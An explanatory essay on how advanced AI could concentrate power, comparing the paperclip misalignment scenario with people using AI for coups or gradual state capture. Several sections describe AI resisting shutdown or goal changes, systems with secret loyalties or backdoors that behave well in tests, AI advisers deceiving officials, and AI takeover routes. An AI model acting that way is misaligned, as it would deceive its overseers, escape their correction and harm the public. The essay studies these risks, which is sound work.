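# Concentration of power through AI: wealthy actors, extremist movements and limits on influence

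## What the concern is

Artificial intelligence could let a small group run a government, an army or a large part of an economy without the cooperation of everyone else. In this outcome, called power concentration, the group makes decisions that bind everyone else, without effective checks. The group could be the heads of a company, a president with a few aides, or an ideological movement. Small groups have ruled large populations for most of history, but they have always needed other people's cooperation, and AI could reduce that need.

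A ruler needs soldiers who obey orders and officials who collect taxes. A rich person with political ambitions needs employees and a willing audience. All these people can refuse, and although one refusal seldom matters, a mutiny or a general strike does. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe this dependence at two levels. Near the top, a head of state relies on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on him, and a chief executive relies on a board and senior managers. Further down, ordinary people have some influence over their rulers because others need their labour, spending and military service. If AI systems take over the work, the fighting and the enforcement of the law, people at both levels lose much of their ability to constrain the powerful by refusing to cooperate.

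The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Hadshar argues that anyone who wants something that big done must currently persuade a great many people that it is good, or at least tolerable. An AI workforce would not need persuading, unless its developers had trained it to refuse.

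No AI system can yet replace an army or a civil service, and forecasts of when one might vary widely. In a survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it gave even odds of the full automation of human labour only by 2116. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. They list a takeover by the people who control such AI as a separate danger from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

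### Wealth, influence and control of a state

Stead and Hobbs, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. This definition covers several things that people do not usually distinguish in ordinary speech.

Wealth is a claim on goods and on other people's work. The owner of a supermarket chain can open or close branches, but her customers can shop elsewhere. Influence over opinion is another kind of power. A newspaper editor decides which story leads the front page, but readers can disbelieve it or cancel their subscriptions. Control of a state leaves people much less room to opt out. A government can raise income tax without each taxpayer's agreement because courts and police can enforce payment.

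People often convert wealth, influence or control of a state into one of the others, as when a rich man buys a newspaper, but only control of a state binds everyone directly. Wealth and influence amount to power concentration once their holders can dictate what a state does or make the state irrelevant. Stead and Hobbs call a case "extreme" only if AI enables a few actors to gain power, they use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that merely grows rich by selling AI meets at most the first condition.

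By that measure, the world is unequal today but far from the extreme. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours, and the three richest men held around $1 trillion between them when Hadshar wrote. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6% of world GDP, which overstates its share because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys.

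### Three routes

Hadshar describes three ways AI could close that distance. The first is a power grab, in which people use AI to seize control of an existing institution such as a government, with AI systems taking the place of human accomplices. In the second, automation moves income from workers to the owners of AI until some company or country is rich enough to sway governments or bypass them. She calls the third epistemic interference, meaning damage to most people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interest. Some of that damage would be deliberate, through secrecy or propaganda, and some would come from events moving too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow.

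Each route can make the others easier. Whoever seizes a government or a leading AI company can steer contracts to friends and decide what the public learns. Great wealth buys political access, which makes a later seizure easier, and it buys the media people get their news from. A confused public is slow to object to a merger or to the dismissal of a judge who stands in the way. Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that she worries most about cases where some or all of these routes operate together, and that she does not mainly imagine power becoming concentrated through just one.

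All this is argument about the future, and Hadshar presents it as such. Experts she consulted disagree about which route matters most, and she calls the epistemic one the least studied. There are good reasons to think that power might stay dispersed. AI may turn out less capable than its developers expect, or competitors may keep catching up. A would-be dictator might hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on him. Perhaps the strongest reason is that nearly everyone who has power now, from presidents to voters, stands to lose it to a newcomer and would fight to keep it. That defence works only if they can tell what is going on, so the epistemic route deserves more attention than it has had.

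Another objection is that some concentration might be useful. A single AI developer would have no rivals to race against, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help design a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours accepts both points but is unsure whether concentration would reduce or worsen the other dangers of AI overall, because the struggle to become the single developer could make people reckless.

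### Who owns frontier AI

The risk depends largely on who holds the best AI systems. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models of their time, mainly because doing so is expensive.

Modern AI runs on specialised chips in data centres that consume as much electricity as a town. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), and they spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter alone. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, though *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, in The Business Times, treats a similar total as AI spending. The investment strains even these companies. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left over after such investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year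 (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), a swing that very few firms could survive.

A developer can rent chips instead of buying them, but this is still very expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a further $417 billion in future leases when it filed for a stock-market listing.

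Competing in AI costs more than training a single model. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $480 million, which many large firms could afford. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that most of an AI company's computing budget goes on experiments before the final training run. Staff are also expensive. A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek pays junior researchers roughly $100,000 to $200,000.

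Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than the list of AI companies suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though the estimate does not capture every chip. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known frontier developers, depend almost entirely on these large cloud companies for their computing, according to Epoch AI. Further up the supply chain, Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

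Control within a company can be narrower still. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the listing, through a single special share. A separate trust, meant to have five independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public-benefit mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The company will redeem the founders' share for nothing, after a transition period, if fewer than three founders remain in the group that holds it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The arrangement can be read as founder control or as a check on shareholders who care only for profit, but either way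 outside investors will have little say.

### How far behind the open models are

The availability of open-weight models counts against this concern. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the parameters of their models, so anyone can download the models and run or modify them on their own machines. These models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, trailing them by months.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leading model. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private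 questions and developers of closed models do not always release their best work. Newer comparisons in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Each comparison covers a single skill, so they do not show that the overall gap has widened since May.

A lag of that size makes it hard for any company to keep an ability to itself for long, but it is weaker protection than it looks. Downloading a model does not give someone the data centre needed to run a million copies of it. And if AI systems do most AI research, progress could speed up so much that a four-month lead would be decisive.

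The lag could also grow. Developers with less computing power keep up partly by training their models on the output of stronger ones. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this technique cuts the computing they need several times over. Frontier developers could prevent much of this by keeping their best models private. Companies also have no obligation to publish their models' weights. Baidu switched from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, while Alibaba has more recently shown signs of moving from open to closed.

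### Using AI and spending AI money

People who talk about AI and power often mean two different things. One is gaining power by using AI, as when a head of government replaces informers with software that reads everyone's messages. The other is gaining power with money made from AI, as when a founder sells shares in an AI company and spends the proceeds on election advertising. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether money from oil would have worked just as well. Oil money could have paid for the same advertising, but without the software, no amount of it would have had the same effect as the surveillance.

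The remedies therefore differ. A cap can limit campaign donations, but it can't stop a chatbot from slanting its advice in its owner's favour. Influence through the model itself calls for other measures, such as inspecting the model for a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Many real cases will mix the two kinds of influence, for instance when a company uses AI profits to buy more chips or lobby against rules on AI.

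AI wealth could still be unusual because of its size. About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a similar fraction might one day pay for AI labour instead. Nobody knows how much of that AI developers would keep as profit. If competition stayed strong, most of the benefit would go to customers through lower prices.

### Two kinds of actor

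Wealthy people and companies already have the means to influence public life. Their aims are mostly ordinary, such as making a profit, lowering their taxes or promoting what they sincerely see as the public good, and wealth is not evidence of worse aims. Extremist movements, meaning groups or loose networks that promote or excuse violence for an ideological end, have extreme aims but usually lack the money, members and expertise to achieve them. The two belong in one inquiry because both raise the question of what happens when someone with extreme aims has the means to carry them out.

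AI might give an extremist movement capabilities it never had before. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AI might also let someone with extreme aims who already has money or office act without the cooperation of people who would object. 80,000 Hours argues that democracies normally keep small groups of extremists from using the state for atrocities because a government needs the support of a large part of the population. Without that check, extremists can do what the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia, where it murdered a quarter of the population between 1975 and 1979. Hadshar also suspects that people willing to seize power by force are more likely than most to have other bad traits, though she allows that somebody might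 take power reluctantly and mean well.

Policies that reduce one of the two dangers can increase the other. Wide access to powerful AI makes it harder for one company or government to dominate, but it also makes dangerous abilities available to violent sects. 80,000 Hours hopes that good enough safeguards would let developers share AI widely without giving such groups those abilities. This is hard to achieve with open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

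## How it differs from the paperclip scenario

The dangers described so far start with people who want power, or who want something so extreme that they would need power to get it. In the best-known story about an AI catastrophe, the people involved want nothing more harmful than paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) to show what could go wrong with a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field.

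### The thought experiment

A well-meaning team builds a superintelligence but makes a serious mistake in designing its goals. Its only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is better than any human at science, planning and persuasion, so it may have no rival able to stop it. Keeping it on an isolated computer might not help, because it could talk its guards into letting it out. It turns the whole earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Nobody could survive this, even though the machine has no malice toward anyone.

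The paperclip story depends on the idea that intelligence can serve any goal, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach an end, and a machine could have plenty of that skill without having sensible ends. Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not share human motives, so even a very clever machine might not realise that paperclips are pointless. By the same reasoning, he thinks a superintelligence could have the sole aim of serving humanity, or one particular human, and feel no urge to rebel.

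The story also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. A machine built to make paperclips will make no more once its operators switch it off, so any plan that prevents the shutdown scores better than one that allows it, even if nobody programmed the machine to preserve itself. More steel and electricity would also let it make more paperclips. Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the goal itself. The machine would expect to make very few paperclips if its goal were changed to making staples, so it would resist anyone who tried to change it.

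Goals that sound more sensible can lead to the same result. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* gives the example of a machine that has to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns all available matter into computers to work on it. A machine built to increase the number of smiles in the world might do so by rearranging people's faces.

A real system's behavior would depend on its circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that extra resources may be useful to a system, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a realistic chance of success. A paperclip machine that its operators could easily catch would do better to keep making paperclips than to attempt a takeover,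 at least until its chances improved.

### Accident and misuse compared

The paperclip scenario is an extreme case of misalignment. When people use AI to seize power, the danger is misuse, because the AI system does what its user wants and the user wants something harmful. The two scenarios differ in six ways.

| | Paperclip scenario | People seizing power with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal is pursued? | The AI system's own, which nobody intended | The goal of the person or group giving the orders |
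| What went wrong? | The developers made a technical mistake | Nobody could stop the person giving the orders |
| Does better alignment help? | Yes, it removes the cause | Only if the system also has limits that its owner cannot override |
| Who gains? | No human being | The group that takes power |
| Who could resist? | Anyone, but only before the system becomes too strong | Officials, staff, courts and rivals, while the group still needs or fears them |
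| What evidence exists today? | AI systems have failed in ways their developers did not intend, but none has taken over a country | People have often seized power, but never with AI in place of their supporters |

In Bostrom's story, even the owner of the paperclip factory loses, and engineers are the obvious people to prevent the disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended. An engineer might then find nothing to repair, and the fault would lie with the company or government that let one person give the system orders nobody else could overrule.

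How hard each danger is to prevent depends partly on who would gain from it. Everyone who believes a paperclip catastrophe could happen has a reason to avoid it, including the people building the machine, though companies may still risk it, as they risk other accidents. Someone would gain from a power grab, and that person has every reason to hide the plan and to argue that safeguards are a waste of money.

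*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that one group can have control while another has lost it. If a machine turns the earth into factories, no human group is in control, whereas after a successful coup a few people might have more control than any ruler in history while everyone else has lost theirs. Until AI replaces them, people can resist a would-be ruler by refusing to help. That would not work against a superintelligence that needs nobody, so almost everything depends on what its developers do before they switch it on.

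The evidence for each danger is incomplete in a different way. People clearly do try to seize power. According to 80,000 Hours, military coups still happen occasionally, though almost never in mature democracies. But a coup that relies on AI instead of human supporters has no precedent, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) says it would require AI far more capable than the systems available in 2025. With misalignment, it is unclear how severe a known kind of failure could become. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that research has established particular ways AI systems can fail, such as when developers specify a goal badly or conditions change after training, but they add that this research alone does not establish a probability of human extinction.

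### The trouble with perfect obedience

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend it to have, but this definition doesn't specify which people. If the paperclip machine did exactly what its operators wanted, they could tell it to stop when they had enough paperclips.

Solving the technical problem in the paperclip story, so that AI always obeys, could make a power grab easier and more tempting. Obedient machines could make a dictator stronger because, unlike soldiers, they would never refuse an order. He would also no longer have to fear that his AI might turn on him.

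In 2003, Bostrom warned that developers might give a superintelligence the goal of serving only a small group, such as themselves or whoever commissioned the work. He listed this alongside the mistake that leads to the paperclip scenario. He proposed giving the machine a philanthropic goal, so that at least every human being would get a significant share of the benefits.

A less ambitious remedy is to build AI systems that obey their users only within limits. Forethought recommends that developers make their systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that systems doing AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties into other systems. Developers need better alignment techniques to make these refusals reliable, but they also have to want the limits, including those that would bind their own chief executives.

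An AI system that refuses orders may be mistaken about what is lawful or right, so its operators need to be able to correct it. A system that resisted correction would bring back the problem in Bostrom's story. A system could in principle avoid this by refusing to take part in a coup while still letting its operators retrain it or switch it off, but a determined owner could then train the refusal away. To prevent that, someone outside the owner's control would have to monitor the retraining.

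### Where the two dangers meet

An AI system that could run an army for a dictator could also use it for its own ends. Both dangers require systems that can plan over long periods and work without human help, and both become more serious as people give these systems control of important institutions. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI systems seize power could instead let the humans controlling them do so.

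An AI takeover could also follow a human coup. Forethought considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear to be loyal. The coup might well succeed for a time, with the leader wrongly believing he was in control, until the systems seized power for themselves. An obviously misaligned system would be less dangerous in this respect, because fewer people would trust it with a coup.

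This overlap means that some precautions work against both dangers. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. An inspector looking for a secret loyalty has much the same task as one looking for a hidden goal that nobody intended. Both need access to the model, its training data and its training code. The inspector would also need to be independent of the company's leaders, because they would be the main suspects if someone had deliberately built a loyalty into the model.

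### One AI project or many

Other precautions reduce one risk but increase the other. Each additional frontier project is another team that could make the paperclip mistake, even if the projects aren't racing. A government might therefore want to merge the leading projects into one and let it proceed slowly. But Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher if a single project is developing frontier AI. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to design any central project so that no one could use it for a coup.

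Competitors are useful partly because they can understand what a rival has built. Forethought warns that outsiders could find it very hard to detect secret loyalties if one project had a large technological lead over its overseers. A merged project would have no competitor of similar ability, so a government would have to create a capable inspector before the merger, and that inspector would have to keep up with the project afterwards.

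The number of AI developers is separate from the number of people who can use what they build. A single project could sell its best system to everyone, while five competing companies could each reserve theirs for a few executives. Limiting the number of developers might make accidents less likely, but it would not by itself keep a dangerous ability away from a violent group. Restricting access might do that, but it would also leave most people dependent on whoever still had access.

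Forethought proposes that developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent institutions. A legislature with its own experts and its own access to frontier AI could check what a president's systems were doing, without the public being given the ability to design weapons. This would spread power less widely than publishing the model, and someone would have to choose the institutions. It still seems a better starting point than limiting the capabilities to one project or giving everyone unrestricted access, because the people most likely to use them as a check on others would get them first.

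### Which takeover would be worse

How much concentration of power to accept for the sake of safety depends partly on how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover. This comparison also affects how valuable alignment research is, since its success could mean that a person rules the world instead of an AI. Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, though he presents *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* as a rough research note.

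Davidson expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, because people and AI systems learn to behave in different ways. Evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans, and ordinary life still does. Developers reward AI systems for appearing helpful and honest, and can watch them much more closely than a society watches its members.

A system that has seized power is unlikely to be average, however. Davidson points out that people's values vary within a fairly familiar range, whereas the values of future AI systems are much harder to predict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems average 70 out of 100 for morality and people average 50, but the AI scores vary far more. If only those scoring below 30 would seize power, the people in that group might average 25 and the AI systems 10. An AI takeover would then be worse than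 a human one, even though most AI systems were better than most people.

Davidson doubts that the comparison is so simple. He thinks that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on how good their long-term aims are. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to instil restraint, but the system might still have fairly decent aims. He also thinks that the people most likely to seize power are unusually self-obsessed, and that humans are more prone than AI to cruelty for its own sake. On the other side, he argues that a ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat anyone. Future AI systems may also do most of their training on automated tasks that reward getting things done, which would make today's polite chatbots a poor guide to their character.

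Readers objected when the note appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead, while a system with unpredictable goals might kill everyone in pursuing them. AI systems do sometimes learn the wrong goal, such as identifying measuring rulers instead of tumours. Another commenter replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a ruler with advanced AI could replace anyone. Supporters of the objection answered that even a tyrant's desires mostly involve other people, and that the survivors of a tyranny might eventually change it.

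The best reason to fear an AI takeover more than a human coup is that people might recover from a coup. But Forethought warns that coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. If they did, people would survive but might never get another chance to choose their rulers. Which outcome is worse would then depend on how much one values survival under permanent rule by someone else, and forecasts about AI cannot settle that.

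### Companies as paperclip machines

Some critics think the paperclip story is about something that already exists. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's version of the story, in which an AI system has the task of picking strawberries. Chiang thinks technology companies already behave as their leaders fear AI will, pursuing a single goal without remorse or insight into what they are doing. He wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon, 2017).

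The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that the parallel was good and extended it to evolution, which favours reproduction, and politics, which favours getting elected, whatever else people may value. But he had a low opinion of the article as a whole. The article's weak point is that its conclusion doesn't follow from the parallel, since companies can be dangerous now and superintelligent machines can still be dangerous later.

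Companies also differ from the machine in the story. Bostrom had already excluded them from his definition of superintelligence because they are too loosely integrated to be a single intellect and do many things worse than one person. A company can't easily turn the earth into factories, because it still needs the cooperation of staff, customers and governments. A company that could do without most of its staff would fit Chiang's description better than any company does today. His analogy therefore works better as a warning about companies using AI than as a reason to stop worrying about AI. According to TIME's profile *Ted Chiang*, he later argued that AI could strengthen a tech oligarchy and weaken workers unless the economy changed.

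### Does the distant future distract from the present?

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, objects to how much attention superintelligence gets. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but reject the assumption that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone decides. They argue that this assumption leaves citizens debating how to control such a machine when they could be deciding what kinds of AI they want.

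Their other main objection is to arithmetic in which even a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out countless future generations can outweigh any harm to people alive now. The 1% is somebody's judgement about an event with no precedent, but it looks like a measurement. They also think the emphasis on extinction suits AI companies, which can fund safety research and appear responsible while avoiding accountability for harm they are already causing.

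The evidence does not support the simplest version of this criticism, that frightening stories make people forget about present problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that attention to immediate problems has also held steady or grown in public debate and policy.

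But AlgorithmWatch's criticism is also about money and access to politicians, which an experiment on individual readers can't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding and regulatory attention are still an open question. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research focused on alignment, but this figure doesn't show that work on present harms would otherwise have received the money.

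Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Their results concern how people respond to messages, not how likely a catastrophe is.

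Loi and colleagues' criticism applies less to power concentration than to the paperclip scenario. They want more attention to imbalances of power between companies, governments and the people they affect, a concern close to Forethought's. In a note, they also acknowledge that one of their main targets, MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper on the intelligence explosion, includes AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges it discusses. But their doubts about speculative forecasts still apply to any argument about a future coup. AlgorithmWatch starts with the power that companies and governments have now, rather than with what they could do if AI became much more capable, as Forethought does.

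## Two imagined takeovers: an AI-enabled coup and a gradual capture of the state

Two hypothetical stories describe how a small group might use advanced AI to take control of a state. In the first, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out for Forethought in 2025, someone stages a coup with AI systems in place of human supporters. In the second, from 80,000 Hours, executives of a fictional company called Apex AI gradually capture the US government while its institutions remain. Both stories are meant as illustrations, not forecasts. They assume AI that is far more capable than today's and can do AI research without people and outperform human experts at tasks such as strategy.

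### Why coups need people

Soldiers or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided the rest of the army stayed out of it. Plotters therefore try to make their success look inevitable, because an officer who thinks the coup has already succeeded has little reason to risk his life resisting it.

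But the plotters still need those battalions, and soldiers often refuse to take part. Civilian officials refuse too. Forethought's example is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. But the next official in line dismissed him. A refusal does little good if a willing replacement is available, and AI could make such replacements very easy to find.

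### How AI could replace them

The most open route to an AI-enabled coup is to give an institution AI workers that obey its leader above everyone else, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Forethought imagines a military that buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival country rises. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to count on them to obey. The developers, under pressure to deliver quickly, train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots would then obey illegal orders from the head of state, including orders that helped him seize power.

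A better rule is hard to write. Presidents and chief executives have real authority, and an AI system that questioned every order would be useless. During a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may disagree about what the law is. The system may also know less about events than a human officer would, and whoever controls its information could lie to it.

AI workers could instead have a secret loyalty, looking for opportunities to help their real master as a spy does. A backdoor is more limited because it makes a system behave abnormally only when it receives particular, rare inputs. In 2025 Forethought judged that developers could already train systems to deceive users, but only crudely and with a lot of technical work, so it would be very hard to train a prominent model this way without anyone noticing. If AI systems did the research, the head of a company could assign this work to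 them.

A small group could also keep the strongest AI for itself. Executives or officials might restrict access on security grounds, perhaps sincerely, and end up with better strategic advice, hacking skills and weapons research than anyone who might want to stop them.

### How many AI workers?

Forethought estimates that a leading AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers at once by 2030. The calculation starts from a forecast by Epoch AI that the largest company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia. Each chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and the forecast assumes that the chips run at 40% of their capacity:

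10⁸ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ operations per second

Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Dividing 10²³ by the higher figure gives 1 million workers, and dividing it by the lower one gives 10 billion. An AI system could also work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for the average American worker, so Forethought raises the range to the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion people.

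The estimate assumes that AI will get as much done per operation as a human brain, which nobody has shown, and that the company will use all its computing power to run these workers, leaving none for training new models. Forethought favours the upper end of the range, partly because it expects AI to become more efficient than the brain. For comparison, the equivalent of about 20 million people work full time in research and development worldwide. Five million AI workers would be a quarter of that number, and fifty billion would be 2,500 times as many. The lower figure would be a huge asset for one company but would not guarantee that it could outwit everyone else.

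### From a company to a coup

Forethought thinks a secret loyalty is most likely to serve an executive at a leading AI company. Suppose the chief executive of such a company wants to control the country. His company first replaces most of its researchers with AI systems, which makes commercial sense and alarms nobody. He has access to the best of these systems and tells them to build loyalty to him into the next generation, and few people remain who could notice. The new systems design their successors and pass the loyalty on, so he has to corrupt the process only once. Inspectors examine the models before the government buys them, but their own AI is weaker, and the company withholds some of its training data as a trade secret.

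The armed forces then buy drones and robots that run on the company's AI. They may test the machines thoroughly, but an AI secretly loyal to the chief executive would behave well in tests. He gives the order as soon as enough machines are in service to occupy the capital and keep the rest of the military from intervening.

The plan could fail at several points. An engineer might notice odd training data early on and tell a journalist, or a rival's AI might be good enough to expose the hidden loyalty. The army might have bought its AI from several suppliers, or kept an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. The chief executive would also be trusting his life to systems he had trained to deceive people.

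A head of state could seize power in fewer steps. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a government centralises AI development for national security and lets only the president and a few officials use its best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks many of the army's robots at once, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. He can do this without having designed the robots if they share weaknesses, which is plausible if their designers were in a hurry and reused the same software.

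A president might not need force to capture the state. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, he could investigate every opponent for offences that officials normally ignore, while staying within the letter of the law.

### The Apex AI story

The 80,000 Hours story describes a gradual capture of the state, in which nobody sends robots into the capital. In 2029, Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists do, and its technology then improves very quickly. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all American AI development into a classified project run by an Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers,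 which matter more than its seats.

By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China pull ahead and cause an economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, usually made by Apex or Paradox, hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035 the economy has tripled. The executives' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, and their security rules determine what the other members find out, so the executives don't need to seize control openly, though they could.

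The council's AI systems secretly favour Apex, so this story is closer to a coup than it first appears. With honest advisers, the president might well have blocked the merger. But the AI companies' growing share of tax revenue does not depend on deception, and it could weaken democracy by itself.

### When a state no longer needs its taxpayers

Governments that live on revenue from oil or minerals often become less accountable to their citizens, a pattern known as the resource curse. Forethought suggests AI could have a similar effect. A government that depends on taxes from workers and consumers has a financial reason to keep them healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them. If a few AI companies pay most of the taxes, that reason weakens and its leaders have more reason to please the companies. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the intelligence curse. It overlaps with what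 Jan Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. In that process, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if nobody plans it.

An example with imaginary figures shows how the incentive changes. Total revenue is 100 in both columns. The government is considering a health programme that costs 4 and raises citizens' tax payments by 10%.

| Imaginary figures | Before automation | After automation |
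|---|---|---|
| Taxes from citizens | 80 | 25 |
| Taxes from AI companies | 5 | 65 |
| Other revenue | 15 | 10 |
| Net gain from the health programme | 8 − 4 = 4 | 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 |
| Loss if AI companies pay 10% less tax | 0.5 | 6.5 |

Before automation, the programme brings in twice what it costs. Afterwards it loses money, though it helps people just as much. The government could once have ignored a threat by AI companies to move a tenth of their taxable profits abroad, but now such a threat endangers its budget.

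The example leaves out a lot. AI might make the state so rich that it could easily afford the programme, and a government can value its citizens' health for reasons other than revenue. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Citizens would also still be able to vote.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, asked why anyone in a country like the United States would take away political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar doesn't expect the vote to disappear. She imagines elections in which party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies, and the winner is whoever promises the best state benefits. In her scenario, voters are getting richer and go along with this, while a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

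For this to happen, AI advice would have to be biased and widely trusted. Hadshar concedes that people might stop using AI if the bias were blatant. She worries more about bias too mild to provoke a boycott, especially if it affects the journalists and judges who are supposed to keep watch on the powerful.

### What might prevent it

Both scenarios depend on one group getting well ahead of the people who might stop it. 80,000 Hours accepts that the expected burst of AI self-improvement might stall and let slower companies catch up. Forethought argues that executives and officials could still abuse their positions even in a country with several good AI companies. Rival companies' expertise also helps only if someone lets them inspect the suspect system.

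Forethought expects armies to be cautious with fully autonomous weapons, but doubts they would stay cautious under a serious threat of war, when each side fears that the other will automate first. This is reasonable, though it rests on a guess about how generals would behave in a crisis none of them has yet faced.

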